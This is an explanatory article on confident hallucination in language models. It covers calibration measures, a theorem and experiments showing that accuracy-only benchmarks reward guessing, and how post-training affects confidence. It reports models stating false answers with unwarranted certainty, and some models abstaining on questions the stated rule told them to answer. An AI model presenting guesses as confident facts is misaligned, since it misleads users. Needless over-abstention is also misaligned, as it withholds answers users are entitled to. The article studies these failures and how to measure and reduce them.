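# Confident hallucination and missing uncertainty signals in language models

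## What a confident hallucination is and how confidence is measured

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a question or an instruction, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Some of that text is false, and the false text usually reads just like the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong (Kalai's birthday is in the autumn), but they look no different from a correct date. Because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, each reply also falsely implied that the model knew the birthday. When three well-known chatbots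 were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they gave three different titles, with years from 2002 to 2007, and every title and year was wrong.

Researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Other researchers have used the word for different failures. In early work on text generation, it meant output that departed from a source document, such as a summary containing a claim not in the original article. Later researchers extended it to false statements about the world and to output that conflicts with the user's instructions or with itself. Researchers still distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.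 DeepSeek-V3's count of two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK" is an example of the first kind, and the invented birthdays are examples of the second.

None of this mentions confidence, and some researchers think it should. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that plausibility alone is not a useful criterion, because current models are fluent and nearly everything they produce sounds plausible. An error is dangerous when the reader gets no cue to check it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, similarly treat an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis offered for consideration. On this account, "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure"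 would have been a mistake about Kalai's birthday but not a hallucination. A confident hallucination, then, is a plausible false statement made with no sign of doubt or with high stated confidence.

Under the narrower definition, a developer could eliminate hallucination by attaching "I may be wrong" to every sentence. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and respond that a uniform hedge carries no information. That seems right, but it means the definition must be paired with a measure of whether a model expresses doubt about the answers that warrant it.

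Some authors object to the word itself. In psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for incorrect narrative detail that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has adopted it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI, and a footnote records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. (One could say the same of confabulation, a symptom of dementia and brain injury.)

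Researchers define the newer word, "confabulation", in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies it only to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in text generation. In the paper's example, a model is asked the same question about the drug sotorasib several times and sometimes names the correct target, sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists through every rewording and setting they try. By their definition, the sotorasib error is a "semantic illusion" because some attempts recover the right answer. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. "Hallucination" remains the common word for the whole class.

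### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers often work with the logarithm of the token probability, called the logprob. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives 0.1 to "15" and then 0.2 to "06", the date has a probability of 0.02, ignoring the hyphen. During pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The text has no labels that mark statements as true or false. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, but no pattern predicts a private person's birthday. *Evaluating large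 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" as an example. A date fits there even if the right one never appeared in the training text. In that case, the model can only spread its probability over many dates, and the software still picks one.

Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after that. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. These steps turn a program that continues documents into one that replies to questions, and developers often use them to try to reduce hallucination as well. When a question has a single right answer, the model can answer correctly,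 make an error, or abstain with a reply such as "I don't know". Which of these post-training encourages depends on the scoring, and a score that counts only correct answers favours guessing over abstaining.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

The birthday replies sound confident, but a model that gave 15-06 a probability of 0.02 could have produced the same four digits. Writers on the subject use "confidence" for the model's probabilities, the wording of its reply and the reader's reaction, and these three may not match.

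Model confidence is the estimated probability that a model's answer is correct, computed from the model's token probabilities or internal state. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use two methods. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For a short free answer, they show the model the question with its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true". The probability of the answer's own words is a less suitable measure because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but its probability is split between them.

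Stated confidence, which some papers call verbalised confidence, is the certainty that a model's text expresses, as a number ("80%") or in words ("I am not sure"). The model generates this text token by token, like any other output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches the model confidence. For example, a model can write "I am certain" before an answer that has a model confidence of 0.3. Yona and colleagues propose that developers should aim to make the two match, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By that standard, a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts should hedge all of them.

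Steyvers and colleagues use the term "human confidence" for the reader's belief about whether an answer is right. Chatbots do not usually display model confidence, so the reader has to judge from the text alone. Steyvers and colleagues show how the two can differ with an invented example in which a model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with a confidence of 0.46, and a reader who sees its fluent explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

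An uncertainty signal is anything in or alongside an output that indicates to the user how likely the output is to be wrong. A hedge, a percentage, or a token probability shown on the screen can serve as one. The birthday answer had no such signal. A signal can also be present but worthless, and checking for this takes two different measurements.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster: of all the days with a forecast of 70% rain, it should rain on about 70%. For Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, perfect calibration means that among predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct, whatever *p* is. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, 80 should be right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute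 it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the AUROC is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

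Now imagine three models that each answer ten questions and get six right. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

| Model | Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on five answers (all right), 25% on five (one right) | 0.05 | about 0.92 |
| C | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A is overconfident. It gives all ten of its answers a confidence of 0.9, but only six are right, so its accuracy is 0.6. Because all the answers fall into one group, the ECE is the difference between confidence and accuracy, 0.30. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

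Model B's answers fall into two groups. In the upper group, confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 1; in the lower group, confidence is 0.25 and accuracy is 0.2. Both gaps are 0.05, so their average, the ECE, is also 0.05. The ECE doesn't show that the upper group is slightly underconfident and the lower one slightly overconfident. There are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 20 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 25%. In the other four, both have 25%, and each tie counts as half. That makes 22 out of 24, or about 0.92.

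Model C has a perfect ECE because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. But its errors get the same confidence as its correct answers, so its AUROC is no better than A's. Yona and colleagues use the same case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. C's figure is useful for deciding whether to use the model at all, because it shows that four answers in ten will be wrong, whereas A's 90% implies only one in ten. However, it doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. Replacing every "90%" in A's output with "60%" would turn A into C, which would remove the whole calibration error without making any mistake easier to find.

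A model with good discrimination can still mislead readers if it is poorly calibrated. If a model gave 99% confidence to its six right answers and 98% to its four wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE would be close to 0.4. A program could use a cut-off between the two figures to separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but a person would see near-certainty in every answer.

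A warning is meant to tell a person or a program which outputs to check. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. Software built on a language model can react to low confidence by withholding the answer, flagging it for the user or searching for better evidence.

A reader who has time to check only five of the ten answers can find all four of model B's errors by checking the five answers at 25%. With A or C, the reader has to pick at random and will find two errors on average. A program that passes on only answers with a confidence above 50% will pass on everything from A and C, including four errors from each. Raising the cut-off to 75% changes nothing for A and blocks every answer from C, including the six right ones. At either cut-off, the program passes on five right answers from B and withholds the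 other five, one of which is also right.

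## The Nature study of why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is by the researchers who collected the wrong birthdays: Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. It follows their longer preprint of September 2025, which contains the proofs. They argue that pretraining produces a model that makes errors even if its training text contains none. Post-training could replace many of those errors with "I don't know", but the tests on which developers compete give no credit for that reply. Their claim about tests is an argument about incentives, supported by an experiment, and is easier to dispute than their claim about pretraining, which is a theorem.

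### Generating answers and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. They imagine an exam called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to mark each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can take this exam, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the model's mark is "valid" for a statement with a probability above 1/|E| and "error" for the rest. The theorem links the result of the exam to what the model generates:

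error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. When both corrections are small, a model that gets 10% of the exam wrong must generate false statements at least about 20% of the time.

The factor of two arises in both ways the model can fail the exam. If it marks a falsehood as valid, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the falsehood's 1/(2|E|) share of the exam. If it marks true statements as errors, it does so because it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. In a calibrated model, statements below this cut-off make up about the same share of the output as of the training text. The true ones are too improbable to fill that share, so falsehoods must fill the rest. Because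 true statements make up half of the exam, the misclassified ones have twice the share of the training text that they have of the exam.

The bound can come very close to the actual error rate, as it does for an unknown birthday. Suppose the only possible replies are the 365 dates, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365 because it has no information about which is right. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It gets the false half of the exam right and the true half wrong, a misclassification rate of 0.5. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

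### Facts that appear once

The misclassification rate for all birthdays is hard to measure. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. One could in principle count these in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, one should expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

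The argument uses an estimator by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear once in the training text helps estimate how many do not appear at all. The proof includes a model that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only for people who are missing from it. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, so the argument does not depend on models forgetting what they have read only once.

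The full result has corrections of its own. For birthdays, with N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term matters when the collection is small. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.9, which makes the bound uninformative. With a million it is 0.12, so if the singleton rate is 20% and δ is again taken as zero, the error rate must be at least about 8%. With 100 million the term falls to 0.015, and the minimum error rate rises to 18%.

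### Why a calibrated model must err

Some programs never hallucinate, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, or one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and abstains on the rest. The theorem allows for them through δ, the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. The program that always abstains gives only one reply, which is rare in the training text, so its δ is large and the bound no longer forces any errors.

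Pretraining tends to make δ small. Its objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log(probability) over the training text, so it is low when the model gives that text high probability. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is one again. They show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If δ is not zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this change should therefore end up with a small δ, and then it must make errors wherever it would fail the exam.

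This is a much weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns a single cut-off. It also has little to do with knowledge, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

The assumptions are fairly strict. Every output is plausible and either valid or wrong, the training text is clean, and users ask the same mix of questions that the text contains. The singleton result also assumes that answers are random and independent of each other, and that each can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the training text, or several ways to phrase a fact, would raise error rates. A cruder simplification is to count a long biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one invented throughout.

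Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished chatbot. The theorem applies to a model that still matches its training text, and post-training can move the model away from that text and teach it to abstain.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. A test that counts only correct answers gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Under this scoring, guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

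Now let the test subtract L points for a wrong answer. With a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)L

on average, and abstaining still earns zero. The guess is worth making if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)L. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + L) > L, so the confidence threshold is

t = L/(1 + L)

For the model with a 30% chance, a penalty of 1 turns an expected gain of 0.3 into an expected loss of 0.4.

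| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of a guess with a 30% chance | Average score of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Two OpenAI models illustrate what the usual score hides. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model by two points, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. (With a penalty of 1, both fall below zero, at −0.51 and −0.04.)

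Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks for comparing models to see how common accuracy scoring is. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, where a model's patch to real software either passes the tests or fails, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The exception is WildBench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, but even under its rubric, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A few tests, such as AA-Omniscience, do penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding such tests helps much while the main ones still reward guessing.

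The *Nature* study proposes changing the main benchmarks instead and stating the scoring rule in each question, which it calls an open rubric. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, is a precedent. It deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know this when they decide whether to guess. Under the preprint's rule, the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because an error loses L = t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means a penalty of 3, which the preprint misprints as 2. The *Nature* version gives one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, which produces the same threshold.

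Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. When it is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can come out ahead, depending on the penalty the test's designers chose. With a stated penalty, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

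### The experiment with four frontier models

The *Nature* study tested four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple consistency check. In this check, the model answers the same question twice, and the system abstains if the answers disagree. The check would probably have blocked the three birthdays in the preprint, since no two of them matched. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats, and it doubles the computation. Semantic entropy and related methods extend the same idea to more samples.

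For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the check raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. If both scores describe the same replies, 28% were wrong and 1% were abstentions without the check, while 9% were wrong and 30% were abstentions with it. The check therefore withheld about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. A developer who added it would lose ten points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

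When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, reports that the four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Evidently, they still didn't abstain on enough of the questions they would get wrong.

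### Objections to the argument

People who ask a chatbot for a birthday rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer, so an open rubric tests a skill that ordinary users seldom call on. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but this harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so they settle for stated thresholds that may be arbitrary or even random. A company that builds software on a model could put the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. This is reasonable for a medical or legal tool where the harm from an error is known. It is less satisfying for a general chatbot, because the developer still has to choose a default for users who state no threshold, and an open rubric does not indicate which default is right.

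Benchmarks may also not be the main pressure towards hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats them as amplifying a baseline of hallucination set by the limits of computation and by flawed data. It also describes a more direct route through reinforcement learning, where a reward model, itself a trained program, often does the scoring. If the reward model favours long and confident answers, training will make detailed fabrications more probable, whatever the public leaderboards measure. Kalai and colleagues concede in their summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but they claim that developers build models to do well on them.

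The evidence for that claim is indirect. The *Nature* experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but did not retrain a model under a different benchmark to see whether it would hallucinate less. OpenAI's own figures suggest that the pressure is not overwhelming, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini, with slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA and about a third of the errors, while the leaderboards were still rewarding guesses. A guess never scores worse than an abstention under accuracy scoring, but nobody has measured how much of the confident hallucination in current chatbots comes from this.

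Other errors occur even when no facts are missing. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" although the prompt contained the word. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues place such errors in the category "poor models", which their theorem covers. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model cannot distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time.

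A new scoring rule can make abstaining score better than guessing on questions a model is likely to get wrong. This helps only if the model's confidence is low on those questions, and it does not improve the model's ability to count. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow a stated confidence threshold.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and abstaining earns nothing. It cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't tell it how likely it is to succeed. According to Moon, to follow the rule a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold t.

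Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a range of confidence thresholds for answering. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but on questions where its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though the rule called for an answer.

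In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), Kim and Jung removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions. They offered 4 points for a correct answer, a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one, and no points for abstaining. Every remaining option was wrong, so abstaining was always best. According to Moon's account of the results, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

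#### I-CALM

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve existing models' decisions by changing only the prompt. Their prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level, states the payoffs, and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The main version gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, or *p* > 0.7. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway so they could check whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

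They tested the prompt on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Without the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. This is an improvement, but a threshold of 0.7 should keep the error rate at or below 30%, because each answer given should have at least a 70% chance of being right.

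Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method, which ranks the answers by stated confidence and keeps the same number from the top. They scored each method by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers given and subtracting one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than abstaining at random. They report that I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on average across three models. Most of that advantage came from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for which I-CALM scored 78% higher. It scored 16% higher for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and about 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

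In a further test with extreme payoffs, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have moved GPT-5 mini's threshold for answering from 0.7 to above 0.99 and stopped nearly all its answers. But the error rate among its answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, lowering the error rate to 28.5%. A correct answer earned only 1 point, so the model should then have always abstained, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would get right. The payoffs evidently influenced the model, but it was not computing expected scores from them.

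#### Abstention without obedience

Moon's November 2026 study separates the effect of the threshold from that of the wording around it. It covers 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of post-training, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and some larger models with up to 32 billion. Moon used the rule from the *Nature* article and, in half of the main comparison, added an instruction to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain".

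At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more at a stricter threshold. Models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, which cannot happen if a model applies the rule to a fixed estimate of its chances of being correct. Depending on the model, this happened on between 1% and 40% of questions.

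A high abstention rate could therefore be mistaken for following the instruction when the model is only reacting to the mention of abstaining. Zong and colleagues saw an extreme case in which Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions after being told to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

Moon also tested whether the models responded poorly to the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 is no response to the threshold and 1 is a perfect response, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers under the "I abstain" format, raising the threshold from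 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

These are small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. Moon ran the four finished small models on a related question set, SimpleQA Verified. They also scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9. Size or training seems to affect whether models respond to the threshold, although the frontier models' negative scores show that they responded without meeting it.

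Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's probability that its answer was true, adjusted it using questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the result exceeded t. This system answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so it did become stricter as the penalty for errors rose. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" format at 0.5, but not at 0.75. Its performance also depended on the questions used for the adjustment. When adjusted on trivia questions from TriviaQA, it was overconfident on the obscure facts in PopQA, and at 0.75 it scored worse than abstaining on everything.

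Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to follow the rule, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Adding the same sentence raised its answer rate to 93%.

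## How post-training changes a model's confidence

A confidence threshold works only if a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, and post-training can weaken that match. The best-known evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI published calibration plots for the pretrained and finished models on the same part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The plots compare the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

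That figure may still look small because it covers all four options, not only the one the model would choose. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to its preferred letter and 0.01 to each of the others, and its preferred letter is right 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.17 for the chosen answers alone but 0.085 across all the options, because the three rejected letters have smaller gaps between their probability and how often they are right.

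The plots cover only answer letters, so they do not show whether GPT-4's written answers sounded more certain after post-training. They also do not measure discrimination, so the model's wrong answers may or may not have become harder to pick out.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-text answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on models from four families. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The pretrained and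 supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

Poor calibration after preference training is not universal, although *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on repairing this damage, describes it that way. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after post-training and reports an improvement. The post-trained models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC across model sizes and with all three methods of measuring confidence.

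When post-training harms calibration, a later correction can undo much of the damage. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that a correction using a pretrained model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Why a reward favours certainty

Imagine a type of question with two possible answers, where the more likely answer is right 70% of the time and the model has no way to tell which cases are the exceptions. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the more likely answer. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss is −ln(probability) of the answer in the training example, so on average it is

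−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Raising *q* further lowers the loss on 70% of the examples, but the increase on the other 30% outweighs this. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, for free-text answers, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. Their experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

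Now suppose that the model learns by reinforcement learning and gets one point for each right answer. The average reward is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

The average score keeps rising until *q*, the probability that the model gives the more likely answer, reaches 1. A calibrated model gives the less likely answer 30% of the time and scores 0.58 points on average. A model that always gives the more likely answer scores 0.70 on average, although it is still wrong in 30% of cases.

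Training moves a model towards certainty in small steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that repeated updates turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it can be very weak. Xie and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 in their experiment. At that weight, moving *q* from 0.7 to 1 in the example above would add a penalty of 0.001 × ln(1/0.7), or about 0.0004 points, for a gain of 0.12.

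DPO has a similar effect without a separate reward. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the same answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes, so the probability never settles at an observed frequency.

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring also does not penalise a model for stating a wrong answer firmly. If a program checks only the date in an answer, "It is 15 June" and "It may be 15 June" earn the same reward, even when the date is wrong. Some developers have designed rewards that do penalise misplaced confidence.

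### Three training methods on the same data

Xie and colleagues at Amazon tested their account by training copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways on the same data from seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions about a passage, school mathematics and trivia. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, one with GRPO using one point for each correct answer, and one with DPO using correct answers as the preferred ones. They measured confidence much as Steyvers and colleagues did. For tasks with fixed options, they used the options' token probabilities, and for mathematics and trivia, they used the model's judgement of its own answer. The results are averages over the seven tasks.

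| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the calibration error (ECE) and improved discrimination (AUROC). The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but its results only partly support this. Both methods lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, since the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks if confidence stays close to 1 while more answers are right.

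The experiment also cannot show how much harm a first round of GRPO does, because Alibaba had already used GRPO in the post-training of Qwen3-4B. It is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards, but the researchers tested the repair on the same seven tasks that supplied the training data. Moon's adjusted confidence scores worked on trivia but failed on obscure facts, which is a reason to doubt that such a repair would carry over to other questions.

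The confidence scores were more extreme than the averages show. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, while accuracy in those nine ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After GRPO, the same nine groups still had a confidence of 1.000, with accuracy between 72% and 99%. After supervised fine-tuning, their confidence ranged from 0.755 to 0.990 and their accuracy from 75% to 99%.

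The starting model still had an AUROC of 0.817 on BoolQ, because tiny differences between its scores, such as 0.9999 versus 0.99999, helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

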